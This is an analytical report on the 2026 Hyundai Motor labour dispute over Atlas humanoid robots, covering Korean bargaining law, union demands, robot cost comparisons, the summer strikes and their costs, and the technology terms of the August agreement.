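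The Ulsan Regional Labor Relations Commission accepted their joint petition on 15 June, according to Newspim's *울산지노위, 현대차 사용자성 인정* (2026). The Investor's *First major test of 'Yellow Envelope' law broadens employer responsibility* covered the decision alongside a similar one on the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean. A month later, Edaily's *현대차, 구내식당 직교섭 하라"던 노동당국…"대리점 영업사원은 교섭의무 X* (2026) reported that the commission had recognised Hyundai as an employer only in part, and not for sales staff at dealerships. Early reports had made the decision sound broader. The Korean Metal Workers' Union accused the commission of siding with Hyundai.

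The case then went to the National Labor Relations Commission, which found that Hyundai was the employer of canteen, security, facilities and cleaning workers for industrial safety purposes. Hyundai challenged that decision in court, Edaily reported on 10 November. The commissions' decisions are provisional, so the courts must now settle the question.

The Supreme Court's judgment of 21 May offers little guidance, because the majority applied the old law and left the new definition of an employer for later cases. Under the old law, an employer needed an express or implied employment contract with the workers. The case arose after a union asked a shipbuilder five times in 2016 to bargain. Financial News' *Supreme Court* (2026) identifies the shipbuilder as HHI (Hyundai Heavy Industries).

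None of this affects the Hyundai union's own right to bargain for regular employees, because Hyundai is plainly their employer. It would matter if Atlas worked near subcontracted staff or replaced them. Under the national commission's reasoning, their unions could probably ask Hyundai to bargain over the danger of collisions with a robot, but that does not necessarily mean they could make Hyundai bargain over losing their jobs.

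### What the union could do about a breach

If Hyundai installed robots at Ulsan and told the union only afterwards, the union's most direct response would be to sue for breach of the collective agreement and ask for an injunction to stop the robots until the Employment Stability Committee had reached a decision. The Supreme Court of Korea has confirmed that both sides must follow an agreement they have signed. But the union would first have to persuade a judge that Article 41 requires consent and covers these robots, and no court has decided whether it would order a company to stop using a robot. Transferred workers could challenge their transfers separately, which might return them to their old jobs without removing the robots.

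A labour relations commission can also give an opinion on what a clause means, and that opinion has the same force as an arbitration award. But the commission interprets only what the two sides have expressly agreed, so it might decline to fill the gaps in Article 41, such as whether the clause covers a trial that moves no workers.

If Hyundai refused to discuss the robots at all, the union could go to court to make it bargain. Refusing to bargain without good reason is also an unfair labour practice, punishable under the Trade Union Act by up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won. These rules can make Hyundai bargain without requiring it to agree to anything.

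That leaves a strike, which would often put more pressure on the company than a lawsuit. Apart from the required procedure, the main limit is the peace obligation, which bars a union from striking to change what a collective agreement already settles while that agreement is in force. The Hyundai union therefore could not safely strike in 2026 to rewrite Article 41 ahead of the 2027 talks, but it could strike over a matter the agreement left open. The more the union insists that Article 41 already covers robots, the easier it is for Hyundai to argue that a new demand about them is an attempt to change the agreement early.

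A strike to enforce Article 41 as it stands, rather than to change it, might not be lawful. The Yellow Envelope Act allows strikes over an employer's clear breach of a collective agreement only if the breach concerns pay and benefits, working time, discipline and dismissal, or safety. A clause on staffing or new technology does not obviously fall under any of these. The union would do better to base its strike on the business decision and its effect on jobs. If a court found the strike unlawful, the union could still be liable for damages, although the act now limits how much individual workers can be made to pay.

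## The January warning and the demands taken into the talks

The Hyundai Motor union publicly objected to Atlas in a newsletter on 22 January 2026, 17 days after the group presented the robot in Las Vegas. In the newsletter, the union claimed a veto over robots. The demands its delegates adopted in April, for guarantees on jobs and working conditions, seem to have been milder. When the union broke off the talks on 12 June, Hyundai had made no offer on those guarantees or on pay.

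### The newsletter of 22 January

The union objected to both robots and the transfer of car production abroad, calling them "one-way traffic" without labour-management agreement, according to 김 (2026), in *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼”*. It expected an "employment shock" if robots came onto the production floor, and told management that not one could enter without an agreement. The Korean word it used for agreement was *habui*, so the union was claiming a right of consent.

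The sentence refers only to the *hyeonjang*, an everyday word for a worksite or shop floor, and does not name a country. This may be why The Korea Times took the warning to cover plants abroad, while the Korean news site Break News limited it to production sites in Korea.

The union also wrote about Hyundai's share price, which rose 80 percent between the start of the year and 21 January. Hyundai had become the third most valuable listed company in Korea, and the union attributed this to investors now seeing it as a company in robots and physical AI (AI that acts in the physical world through machines) rather than a carmaker. The Asia Business Daily (2026) quoted the union as writing that it did not know "whether to laugh or cry".

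The union wrote that two Korean plants were short of work because Hyundai had moved production to the Metaplant. In a report carried by Lokmat Times, it also pointed to Hyundai's plan to raise the Metaplant's output from under 100,000 vehicles a year to 500,000 by 2028. That probably exaggerates the expansion by comparing actual output with future capacity. *Hyundai Union Flags 'Employment Shock' Over Atlas Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Cygnus, 2026) says capacity is planned to rise from 300,000 to 500,000.

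It is harder to judge whether the Metaplant caused the shortage. It builds the Ioniq 5, which Ulsan also makes, so it could well have taken over orders that Ulsan used to fill. But weak demand would have had the same effect, and the union did not publish figures that would separate the two causes. The union's fear about future production had a firmer basis, since by June the Employment Stability Committee was discussing the much larger transfer of Tucsons and Palisades.

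### Three workers against one robot

The union compared the cost of workers and robots on a line that runs 24 hours a day, where each position needs three people on eight-hour shifts. At an average salary of 100 million won each, those three people cost 300 million won a year, while a robot needs only upkeep once the company has bought it. The union argued that, in the long run, this difference would give profit-seeking owners a convenient justification for replacing people.

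Most press reports left out the robot's purchase price, which makes the comparison look careless. *When Atlas Enters the Factory, Is Korean Society Ready?* (Lee Hyo-sang, 2026) gives a fuller account. The union put the price of an Atlas at two to three years of a production worker's pay, and upkeep after that at about 14 million won, presumably per year. Based on the union's salary figure, the robot would cost 200 to 300 million won. The Asia Business Daily cited a financial-sector estimate of $130,000, or about 200 million won, the low end of that range.

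These figures are enough to work out how soon a robot would pay for itself, if it worked as fast as a person and never stopped:

| Workers replaced | Salaries saved per year, less upkeep | Payback at 200 million won | Payback at 300 million won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 286 million won | 8 months | 13 months |
| Two | 186 million won | 13 months | 19 months |
| One | 86 million won | 28 months | 42 months |

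The number of shifts matters more than the price. On a line that runs 16 hours a day, a robot can replace at most two people per position, however cheap it is to run at night. Speed also affects how many people a robot can replace. A robot that worked around the clock at half a person's pace would do the work of one and a half people, and at 200 million won it would pay for itself in about 18 months.

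Boston Dynamics has not published a price for Atlas, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications and is not a strong source on robotics. AI CERTs writes that securities analysts in Seoul estimated $130,000 to $140,000 by assuming that buyers would want to recover the price within two years, measured against the cost of one shift. If so, the estimate shows what Hyundai would have to charge to make Atlas attractive to a factory, and using it as evidence that the robot will pay for itself in two years would be circular.

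Notebookcheck also treats $130,000 as a cost that Hyundai has yet to reach. Joint gears and actuators, the parts that move the robot's limbs, make up more than half of the price, and Hyundai wants to make them 70 percent cheaper by 2030. That would cut the robot's price by more than a third, so the first units could cost considerably more than the union assumed.

The analysts' figures also leave out the costs of maintenance, fitting the robot into a production line, and safety alterations. The union counted maintenance but apparently not the other two. It may also have understated the cost of a worker. Its figure of 100 million won is about $65,000 at the exchange rate The Asia Business Daily used, whereas Samsung Securities assumed $80,000 a year, perhaps because it included employment costs beyond salary.

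The quoted passages do not give the robot's lifetime either. If a 200-million-won Atlas lasted five years, it would cost 54 million won a year including upkeep, about half of one salary. If it lasted only two years, it would cost 114 million won a year, more than one worker but much less than three.

The assumption of continuous work is probably the most optimistic one. Notebookcheck lists overheating joints, poor balance and imprecise handling among humanoid robots' current problems. In a trial at BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure 02, a humanoid from the American company Figure AI, worked for 1,250 hours over 11 months, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant* (2026). Running day and night would have meant about 8,000 hours. Figure 02 is a different robot and this was a trial, so Atlas may do much better, but nobody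 had shown a humanoid covering three shifts in a car plant when the union made its comparison.

The comparison is therefore too favourable to the robot as a forecast for 2028, but it explains Hyundai's incentives more convincingly. On the union's figures, even an Atlas that replaced one worker would be worth buying if it lasted more than about three and a half years, and the union was explicitly writing about the long run.

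### The second newsletter and the president's reply

Cygnus reported that Hyundai did not formally respond on the day. Jang Jaehoon, vice chairman of Hyundai Motor Group, had already argued at the Las Vegas show that robots would create new types of jobs. InsideEVs quoted him as saying that people would have to "guide, supervise and maintain" them. In April Hyundai's president, José Muñoz, said that nobody should see robots merely as a way to reduce the workforce, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai's Munoz* (2026). Neither executive promised anything to the workers who now do the repetitive work, and someone who loses a parts-sequencing job will not necessarily get one maintaining robots.

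On 29 January the union published a second, angrier newsletter. The union said it would have to "overturn the table" if management acted alone, Break News reported. It expected Hyundai to move production first to foreign plants that could use robots, then spread the remaining work among its Korean plants until some stood idle, and finally build new, highly automated factories in their place. On this theory, the Metaplant threatened Korean jobs even before any Atlas robots reached Ulsan.

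The union's evidence for the last step was a project called DF247, which it said the group's leaders had discussed at a strategy forum on 7 January. The name refers to a "dark factory" that runs 24 hours a day, seven days a week, and needs no lights because nobody works there. *Lee calls on workers to swiftly adapt to 'unavoidable' AI robotics era* (2026), in The Korea Times, quotes the union as writing, "There is no place for humans anywhere in the plan." The description of the project came from the union, and a discussion among executives does not amount to a decision to build such a factory in Korea.

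That afternoon South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, told his senior aides that a union seemed to have declared it would keep robots out. He did not name the Hyundai union, and he suggested the declaration might be a protest tactic. He compared the situation to the machine-breaking that followed the introduction of steam engines. He said that nobody could stop "the massive wagon" once it was rolling, and that people would have to learn new skills and adapt quickly.

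The president's forecast was still close to the union's. He expected AI robots to work in dark factories around the clock, the owners of the machines to become immensely rich, and most people to struggle to find work. He wanted the country to start preparing, and called for a serious discussion of a "basic society", his term for a broader social safety net. But he treated the robots' arrival as settled and looked to the state to deal with the consequences, whereas the union wanted a say in whether they arrived at all.

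The Korean Metal Workers' Union answered the same day, denying that the branch had ever engaged in a "21st-century Luddite movement", according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Says 'The World Is Coming Anyway'... Metal Workers' Union Responds*. The branch had objected because management bypassed it, and had asked to discuss safety, working methods and job security under the collective agreement.

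This is the clearest statement from the union side that it did not oppose robots as such. It is also milder than what the branch itself had written. The branch had demanded consent, not just discussions, and had said that Atlas was unwelcome to workers whatever the circumstances. The two positions are consistent if the union wanted to negotiate terms and was using a veto to ensure that negotiations took place, as it had with earlier production changes.

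### Critics and defenders

Public reaction was mostly hostile. Lee Hyo-sang collected online comments that called the union's members Luddites or told Hyundai to replace them all and cut car prices. Others blamed the union for a fall in the share price that began after the newsletter.

Business reporters compared Hyundai with Tesla, which was already testing its Optimus humanoid in Texas and has no company-wide union. Korea JoongAng Daily warned that obstacles imposed by the union were widening the gap between Hyundai and its rivals. This argument is weak for 2026 because Hyundai had not yet planned any deployment in Korea for the union to delay. The newspaper also cited Europe as having little union resistance to humanoids, but its most detailed example was BMW's trial in South Carolina.

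In the same article, Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, recommended getting Korean unions "on board". She cited Germany, where she believed strong unions supported humanoids. German workers may find it easier to welcome robots because their works councils have legal rights.

Some commentators supported the union, or at least its right to object. Kim Byung-kwon, head of the Green Transition Institute, told Lee Hyo-sang that national bodies for social dialogue should have built a consensus on AI before a conflict arose. Song Gwan-cheol of the Korea Labor and Society Institute described a recurring dispute in which companies introduce a tool as a convenience, see no need for consultation, and later use it to replace workers. In his survey of call-centre staff, only 1.5 percent reported any labour-management consultation before AI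 agents arrived. Hyundai's workers were unusual in having a union strong enough to make the same complaint a bargaining demand.

### The demands adopted in April

The union's delegates settled the 2026 demands on 16 April at an extraordinary meeting in Ulsan, as The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Union Demands Even Larger Performance Bonus Than Samsung Union* (2026) reported. That report lists no AI demand. Financial News' *We Want 30% of Net Profit* (2026), published on the eve of the talks, mentions demands about AI and humanoid robots but does not quote them. The most precise wording comes from Choi (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Company labor union declares breakdown in this year's wage negotiations*: "guarantees on employment and working conditions" related to AI. The main demands in these reports were as follows:

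| Subject | Demand |
|---|---|
| AI | Guarantees on employment and working conditions |
| Base pay | 149,600 won more a month, on top of seniority rises |
| Performance pay | 30 percent of the previous year's net profit |
| Regular bonus | A rise from 750 to 800 percent |
| Wage system | A fixed monthly wage for production workers |
| Retirement | A later retirement age, up to 65, to match the start of the national pension |
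| Hiring | Regular employees to replace those who leave |
| Working hours | Shorter hours without more intense work |

As Choi words it, the AI demand is for a guarantee that jobs and conditions will be protected. It does not mention robots, and it would let Hyundai install them as long as the guarantee was met. How much it would protect workers depends on whether it covers only dismissals or also the number of jobs.

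The union may have dropped its demand for a veto because it believed it already had one under Article 41 of the collective agreement. Wage talks were also an awkward place to demand new procedural rights, since the agreement was not due for renegotiation until 2027. The union did not explain the change publicly, so it could equally have asked in January for more than it expected to get.

Financial News reported that Kia's union demanded mandatory consultation whenever the company introduced new technology or machines, along with a guarantee of total employment, which presumably meant the overall number of jobs. Consultation was less than the consent that the Hyundai union had claimed, but Kia's union was more explicit about when the company would have to consult it.

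Several of the Hyundai union's other demands would also have changed how robots affected its members. Production workers earn an hourly wage that Hyundai converts into monthly pay, so they lose money if automation shortens their hours. The fixed monthly wage the union demanded would prevent that, and both newspapers interpreted it as a precaution against robots. The hiring demand went further than Choi's wording on AI, because it would rule out job cuts through attrition. A later retirement age would slow such cuts but leave fewer openings for young workers.

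In July, 이 (2026) argued in *완성차 하투, 임금보다 '미래 일감' 요구…AI·로봇이 바꾼 노사협상* that Korean carmakers' unions now cared more about future work than about wages. The Hyundai union's list of demands only partly supports this, since its pay demands were very large. Based on Hyundai's 2025 net profit of 10.36 trillion won, the performance pay alone would have cost 3.1 trillion won. The union wanted to share this money with workers at partner companies inside the plants.

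Business groups objected mainly to that sum. Financial News compared it with Hyundai's operating profit of 2.5 trillion won for the first quarter of 2026. This makes the demand look larger than the company's earnings, because the payment is yearly and the profit covers only three months. The newspaper also wrote of efforts to block AI and robots, a description that fits the January newsletter better than the demand for guarantees that Choi reported.

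### From the opening meeting to the breakdown

The negotiators held their opening meeting on 6 May in the Donghaeng Room at the Ulsan plant, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor union escalates strike action* (2026). A week later union members rallied outside the plant's main building to launch their campaign. On 18 May, while the talks were under way, the group announced the 25,000 robots to investors.

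AI was a central item at the eighth session, held on a Thursday in early June, probably the 4th. Herald Business reported that the union called for joint discussions to prepare for job insecurity caused by AI and said Hyundai "must not" use AI to replace workers. Hyundai answered that existing laws were sufficient and that it was too early to predict AI's effect on employment.

The union was now asking for consultation and, more ambitiously, a limit on what AI could be used for. If Hyundai accepted the limit literally, Atlas could help a person sequence parts but could not take over the job. The group planned for the robot to take over that job in Georgia.

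Hyundai had a reasonable point that the effects on jobs were hard to predict, but the group was confident enough in the technology to tell investors how many robots to expect and when the first would arrive. Uncertainty about jobs is also a poor reason to refuse joint discussions, because the two sides could use them to work out the likely effects.

At the same session, the union also asked for regular pay-grade increases for retirees whom Hyundai rehires on fixed-term contracts, leave on promotion for all members, and cheaper commuter buses. Hyundai refused the pay-grade increases because it had already improved the rehired retirees' conditions, and defended the bus fares by citing a 1995 agreement under which members pay half the cost. It also declined to discuss subcontracted workers, saying they were not a party to the talks.

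Hyundai's chief executive, Choi Young-il, asked the union to consider falling sales, weaker second-quarter earnings and a fire at a Mobis factory in India. Lee Jong-cheol, head of the Hyundai union, replied that talks held only as a formality were "meaningless". The union based its performance pay claim on 2025 profits, while management was worried about profits in 2026.

The talks broke down at the 11th session on 12 June. The union had asked for a single offer covering its 12 separate demands, and management declined to make one. The union complained that management kept repeating only that things were "difficult" and had offered nothing on wages either (설, 2026, *현대차 노조, 임협 교섭 결렬…25일 파업 찬반투표*). Lee Jong-cheol took the lack of an offer after more than a month of review as proof that Hyundai did not want to negotiate.

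When the union broke off the talks, it complained about the lack of an offer and about Hyundai's ability to pay, according to the statements that Choi and 설 reported. It did not single out AI, so the break was not over Hyundai rejecting a particular rule on robots. The union also announced that working-level talks and the Employment Stability Committee would stay open.

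## The strikes and how far they were about robots

Members of the Hyundai union voted on 24 June 2026 to authorise strikes, and the union struck 15 times between 13 July and 21 August. Robots were among the union's concerns, but pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers were far bigger obstacles to an agreement. Many foreign reports nevertheless described the strikes as the first against humanoid robots.

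### The vote and the first offers

News reports put support for the strike at either over 86 percent or 92 percent, and both figures are correct. Of the union's 39,668 members, 37,348 voted and 34,371 were in favour, according to *현대차 노조 파업 가결⋯찬성 86.65%* (양, 2026). That is 86.65 percent of all members and 92.03 percent of those who voted. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) mistakenly gives 92 percent as the share of all members.

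The result is weak evidence of what members thought about robots. In 2025, before Hyundai announced its plan for Atlas, 90.93 percent of ballots were in favour of a strike, according to 이데일리's *현대차 노조, 파업 투표 92% 찬성* (2026). Support rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Members also voted on industrial action as a whole, so those who feared Atlas would have voted the same way as those who wanted a larger bonus.

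The state commission ended its mediation the next day, which gave the union the right to strike. The union first refused to work extra shifts, mostly at weekends and on holidays. This reduced Hyundai's output without stopping regular production.

Meanwhile Hyundai's chief executive, Choi Young-il, had asked the union to return to the table, and negotiators met again on 2 July. 양 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 임단협 장기화 조짐…14차 교섭 '분수령'*, reported that the company's first full offer was 79,000 won more a month in base pay, performance pay of 350 percent of a month's wages plus 9 million won, and ten company shares. Hyundai also offered smaller improvements, such as better allowances for hot or hazardous work and repairs to old company housing.

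By 8 July Hyundai had made a third offer of 89,000 won, a performance bonus of 350 percent plus 10 million won, and 15 shares. The union was asking for 149,600 won and 30 percent of net profit. It rejected the offer at the 15th session that day, and its strike committee then called the first strikes (이, 2026, *현대차 노조, '성과금 350%+1000만원' 거부…부분 파업 결의*).

### Fifteen strikes in six weeks

On 13 July the morning shift stopped work at 1:30 p.m. and the afternoon shift at 10:10 p.m., each two hours early. Because both shifts use the same production lines, the lines stopped for four hours in total. This is why some reports give the total for the strikes as 60 hours, the time each shift struck, and others as 120, the time the lines were stopped.

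| Dates in 2026 | Strikes | Hours per shift each day | Total hours per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 July | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 20–22 July | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 29–31 July | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 12–14 August | 3 | 4 to 6 | 14 |
| 19–20 August | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 21 August | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **15** | | **60** |

iNews24 reported the totals of 15 strikes and 60 hours. The figures for 12–14 August follow from a running total of 44 hours by 14 August, which 中新经纬's *工资谈判陷入僵局，韩国现代汽车工会时隔10年将举行全面罢工* (2026) took from the Korean news agency Yonhap. 황 (2026), in *현대차 노조, 휴가 끝나자 '4일 파업'···하반기 신차·실적 비상*, described a four-day strike after the summer break, so the union probably dropped one day when formal talks resumed on 18 August.

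Workers at parts makers also went on strike on 15 July, adding to the disruption. Segye Ilbo, a Korean daily, expected some Ulsan lines to lose up to eight hours, four of them because of the Hyundai strike.

When negotiators met on 18 August, after 41 days without a formal session, Hyundai made no new offer on pay or bonuses. In response, the union called five more days of strikes, including a full eight-hour strike on 21 August. Lee Jong-cheol, the head of the union, said he would hold another session only after lower-level talks made progress (최, 2026, *자동차·철강 '파업 전운'…현대차 10년 만에 전면파업, 포스코는 58년 만에 깨지나*). Choi Young-il called for a quick settlement because members were losing wages and suppliers were struggling to survive.

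Hyundai was also under pressure from its sister company, Kia, which had just offered its own workers 95,000 won a month, 350 percent plus 11.5 million won, and 45 shares. Each part of the offer matched or exceeded Hyundai's, although Kia's union had not yet gone on strike. If Kia had settled first on those terms, Hyundai's members would have lost more than five days' wages and still had the worse offer.

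The strike on 21 August was the union's first full strike since 2016. It stopped every line at Ulsan, Jeonju and Asan for 16 hours, as 第一财经's *韩国现代汽车工会时隔10年举行全面罢工* (2026) reported. About 3,000 workers rallied outside the group's headquarters in Seoul. The union had planned two more four-hour strikes, for 24 and 25 August, but it suspended the one on the 24th so that negotiators could meet. They talked overnight and reached the tentative agreement, and the union never held the strike planned for the 25th.

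### What the strikes cost

Lost production is usually estimated at 54,000 or 55,200 vehicles. Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026) gave the first figure, which is based on Hyundai's hourly output. At 450 vehicles an hour, 120 hours of stopped lines comes to 54,000. *양재동서 피켓 치켜든 3000명에 도로 마비...현대차 노사 갈등 '최고조'* (황, 2026), published on the day of the full strike, gave the second, along with an estimate of 2.3 trillion won in lost sales. It is less clear who produced the estimates in that article. Over the same 120 hours, 55,200 vehicles would mean 460 an hour, so the two production estimates probably differ only in the hourly rate.

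The sales estimate of 2.3 trillion won is close to the total implied by an hourly figure. On the morning of the first strike, *현대차 노조, 오늘부터 3일간 2시간씩 부분파업 돌입* (설, 2026) reported an expected loss of 18.7 billion won for each hour the lines were stopped, which comes to about 2.24 trillion won over 120 hours.

Financial News put lost sales at 20.128 billion won, which cannot be right. That would be only about 370,000 won per car, and the whole dispute would have cost Hyundai roughly one hour's sales. The English article may have misconverted the Korean units. A figure a hundred times larger, 2.0128 trillion won, would be about 37 million won per car and much closer to the other estimates.

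A fourth estimate is harder to reconcile with these. *현대차 생산 차질 4만여대···노조 추가 파업 단행* (권, 2026) reported on 12 August that Hyundai had already lost 42,510 vehicles. The strikes up to the end of July had stopped the lines for 60 hours, which explains a loss of about 27,000 vehicles at the usual rate. The difference may come from the extra shifts members refused to work and the strikes at parts makers. If so, adding the August strikes would bring the total to nearly 70,000 vehicles, and the usual estimates understate the full effect of the dispute.

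The money figures are all for lost sales, so they overstate the damage to Hyundai's profits, because a carmaker doesn't pay for parts it never uses and can build some of the missing cars later. Still, the dispute was much larger than the previous year's, when a partial strike cost Hyundai about 400 billion won, according to Lee.

Suppliers were less able to absorb the losses. Hyundai has about 5,500 suppliers of parts and manufacturing services, most of them small firms two or three steps down the supply chain. Kim Pil-soo, a professor of automotive studies at Daelim University, estimated that a four-hour strike cost 100 to 200 billion won in direct production. He put the total loss, including suppliers and logistics, at three or four times that (설, 2026, *하루 8시간 멈춘 현대차 라인…협력사도 피해 확산 우려*), but did not explain how he arrived at the multiple. An employee of one supplier complained in the same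 article that its workers earned about a third of what Hyundai's did and had to stay home unpaid whenever Hyundai's went on strike.

### The case for calling it a robot strike

The Wall Street Journal called the July action "the car industry's first factory stoppage addressing humanoid robots". Byun Jun-hwan, one of the union's main negotiators, told the newspaper that the plan for Atlas was a sticking point and that the union had "to ensure there are safeguards in place". Signs at Ulsan called for "pre-emptive action" over robots. Pearl (2026) relayed these details in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*. Byun's remark is good evidence because he was negotiating while the strikes were going on.

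Korean press coverage also gives some evidence that the dispute was partly about robots. The day after the vote, Lee described factory automation as a "new core agenda" that had obstructed the talks, and reported that the union threatened to strike unless Hyundai accepted its demand for AI-related guarantees. On 3 August, after three rounds of strikes, *현대차 노사, 하계휴가 이후 협상 재개…8월 제시안이 임단협 분수령* (설, 2026) still listed job security under AI and robots among the key issues.

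Demands that did not mention robots could also be a response to them. The fixed monthly wage would protect members' incomes if automation reduced overtime and night work. Pearl saw the later retirement age as a hedge against job cuts through attrition.

New hiring is the clearest example. In early July the union wanted guaranteed recruitment because it expected the shift to new kinds of cars to make jobs less secure. 양 reported that management wanted to keep staffing flexible, partly because of automation. The two sides were therefore arguing about how many people an automated factory would need, even if Atlas was only one of the machines involved.

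The Journal's wording is therefore defensible, since a stoppage can "address" robots without being mainly about them. Other outlets used stronger language. Semafor's *Hyundai workers in South Korea strike over humanoids* (2026) put robots in the headline, although the article also mentioned the deadlock over wages and bonuses. Ars Technica's *Fear of humanoid robots spurs human workers to strike* (2026) stated that negotiations had broken down over the plan to deploy the robots. But the union did not single out AI when it broke off the talks in June. It complained that Hyundai had made no offer.

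Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, linked the strikes to robots most strongly, reporting that a strike began on 15 July because the union opposed Atlas on the production line. The strikes had begun two days earlier, and Hyundai had not scheduled any deployment in Korea. Yoo's article also includes evidence against its headline: a Hyundai official said on 13 July that labour and management had agreed to study and discuss the matter jointly and had decided nothing yet. In late August, Prawitz, in *Hyundai Strike*, still wrote that plans for humanoid robots had triggered the dispute.

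### Hyundai's statement in July

Hyundai disputed this coverage in a statement to Ars Technica, which published it on 22 July. The company said the union's demands were mainly about compensation, such as wages, bonuses and a later retirement age. It also said that any use of robots at its Korean plants was "not part of the current labor-management discussions" (*Hyundai claims humanoid robot plan is not part of talks*, 2026).

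The statement is probably true but narrow, because Hyundai had not announced any Korean deployment to discuss. Robots still played a part in the talks. The union was asking for protection in case Hyundai deployed them in Korea, and the negotiators had discussed AI and jobs in early June and again in July.

Hyundai also had reason to play down the issue of robots, because it was promoting Atlas to investors and a strike against the robot would have been awkward publicity. The union could expect more attention abroad for a fight over robots than for one over bonuses. What the two sides offered and refused is therefore better evidence of how far the dispute was about robots than how either side described it.

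In the same statement, Hyundai promised to decide on Atlas at other sites "in dialogue with the employees and workforce representatives", as quoted in Slashdot's *Hyundai Claims Humanoid Robot Plan Is Not Part of Talks*. This amounts to consultation, and Hyundai did not concede the right of consent that the union had claimed in January.

### What kept the two sides apart

By 7 July, six days before the first strike, the two sides had reportedly found common ground on a joint response to new technologies such as AI and batteries, and on consultation about new businesses and staffing. On 8 July they also agreed to commission a joint study of the fixed monthly wage, the pay demand most closely connected to automation. The union called its first strikes later that day. The timing suggests that robots were not the main obstacle, since the talks were making progress on them but failing on pay.

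The technology agenda was not completely settled, though. According to 설's August article, the union wanted Hyundai to be required to consult it before introducing AI or robots, and to guarantee jobs and working conditions. A general commitment to respond jointly would give workers much less. The article may have just repeated the original demands, or the negotiators may have postponed the difficult part.

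Hyundai's position later in July is stronger evidence. *현대자동차, 임금협상 접점 없이 또 파업···29~31일 4시간씩 진행* (권, 2026) reported that the talks were stuck on the regular bonus, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers. Hyundai indicated that it might offer more pay if the union withdrew its core demands, which did not include the one on AI.

The same three issues divided the two sides on 18 August, and Hyundai maintained that none of them belonged in that year's wage talks:

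- **Regular bonus.** The union wanted to raise it from 750 to 800 percent, worth about half a month's wages a year. Unlike a one-off payment, this would have committed Hyundai to a higher cost every year.
- **Dismissed workers.** The union wanted Hyundai to take back members it had dismissed for unlawful acts during past union activity. Hyundai replied that the dismissals had been lawful and that it had no reason to reverse them.
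- **Retirement age.** Hyundai wanted to wait until politicians had debated the subject and changed the law.

These disputes were hard to settle by compromise. The two sides could agree on a figure between 89,000 and 149,600 won, but Hyundai had to either reinstate a dismissed worker or refuse. This helps explain why the talks stayed deadlocked for so long even though the company was willing to discuss more money.

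The union's public case was mostly about compensation. At the rally on 21 August, Lee Jong-cheol said members were striking for fair compensation for their efforts (최, 2026, *정년은 늘리고, 납품단가는 올려라*). The crowd also chanted for job guarantees. However, the Korean Metal Workers' Union had organised the rally for the whole car industry, with demands about supplier prices and bargaining rights for subcontractors, so the chants are weak evidence of what the Hyundai branch was striking for. On 24 August, just before the final session, *현대차 노조, 24일 파업 유보⋯임협 교섭 재개 예정* (최, 2026) listed the open issues as pay, the regular bonus, dismissed workers and the retirement age.

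Robots might still explain why the union fought harder than in 2025, but so might the bonuses that Samsung Electronics workers won in May after threatening to strike. Yonhap estimated that these were worth almost $400,000 for each worker in the memory-chip business. Kim Pil-soo thought Hyundai's union had learned from this that it could gain more by holding out. His explanation does not depend on Atlas, and it fits the union's demand for 30 percent of net profit well.

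The retirement age is the hardest issue to classify. The union connected it to insecurity about future jobs, but also wanted to close the gap between retirement and the start of the national pension, which would have existed without robots. Newspaper accounts of the talks list the disputed demands, but not how much the union would have given up on one to win another, so fear of automation may have made the union more stubborn about retirement and hiring.

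## What was agreed about robots and other new technology

In August 2026 Hyundai promised to keep the union informed about new businesses and technologies, and the two sides promised to respond jointly to changes in the industry. None of the reported terms gives the union a veto over robots, limits the number of robots or protects workers from losing their jobs to them. A draft from early July included consultation on AI and several other subjects, but it is unclear whether the two sides signed it.

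### The special agreement drafted in July

On 6 July, a week before the first strike, Edaily reported that the negotiators were close to a special agreement on the shift to new kinds of vehicles. The draft covered the introduction of AI, the operation of electric-vehicle plants, in-house battery production and the hydrogen fuel cell business. Edaily's headline used the Korean word for consultation, *hyeobui*. If the draft used the same word, Hyundai would have had to discuss these subjects with the union but could still have decided them alone.

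On robots, the draft would have added only a little to existing law, since the Participation Act already requires Hyundai to consult its labour-management council about new machinery. The main gain would have been a contractual promise to the union itself. The draft also covered business decisions that the council might never discuss in detail, such as whether Hyundai makes its own batteries. That question matters to members who build engines and transmissions. The 2023 special agreement had also tried to reassure them, The Asia Business Daily reported at the time.

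The negotiators could have signed the July draft as a separate document, included it in the August deal or dropped it. Hyundai's summary of the August deal, as published by The Korea Times and other outlets, does not mention a special agreement, batteries or fuel cells, but it includes promises about new businesses and technologies that overlap with the draft. The negotiators most likely included a shorter version of the draft in the August deal, though they could also have signed a separate agreement that attracted little attention amid the news about pay and strikes.

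If they did absorb it, the union seems to have lost some ground. The reported promise changed from consulting in July to sharing information and responding jointly in August, which is vaguer. The August terms mention robotics by name, while Edaily's summary of the draft referred only to AI. Either way, the two sides had agreed on most of this before the strikes began, and six weeks of strikes apparently added little or nothing to the union's rights over technology.

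### The terms of 25 August

Hyundai presented the tentative agreement to the public in a press release, and the union presented it in a newsletter for members. Reports about the technology terms rely mainly on the press release. *Hyundai Motor Reaches Tentative Labor-Management Agreement* (Lee, 2026) includes a picture of the newsletter and cites union figures. Its list of terms is one of the longest and includes both the summer holiday allowance and talks on problems at individual sites, but it has no item on robots or AI.

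Lee may simply have left that item out. Even so, the best-known version of the technology terms comes from the side that wants to introduce the robots, and the signed text could put the emphasis elsewhere. Hyundai's version has four parts:

| Reported term | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Both sides consider physical AI and robotics essential to Hyundai's competitiveness and survival | No specific action |
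| Hyundai will share its progress on new businesses and technologies transparently | Notice, with no stated deadline or level of detail |
| The two sides will respond jointly to changes in the industry | Probably some form of consultation, with no stated procedure |
| The two sides will work together on productivity, manufacturing competitiveness and institutional reform | Cooperation from the union as well as the company |

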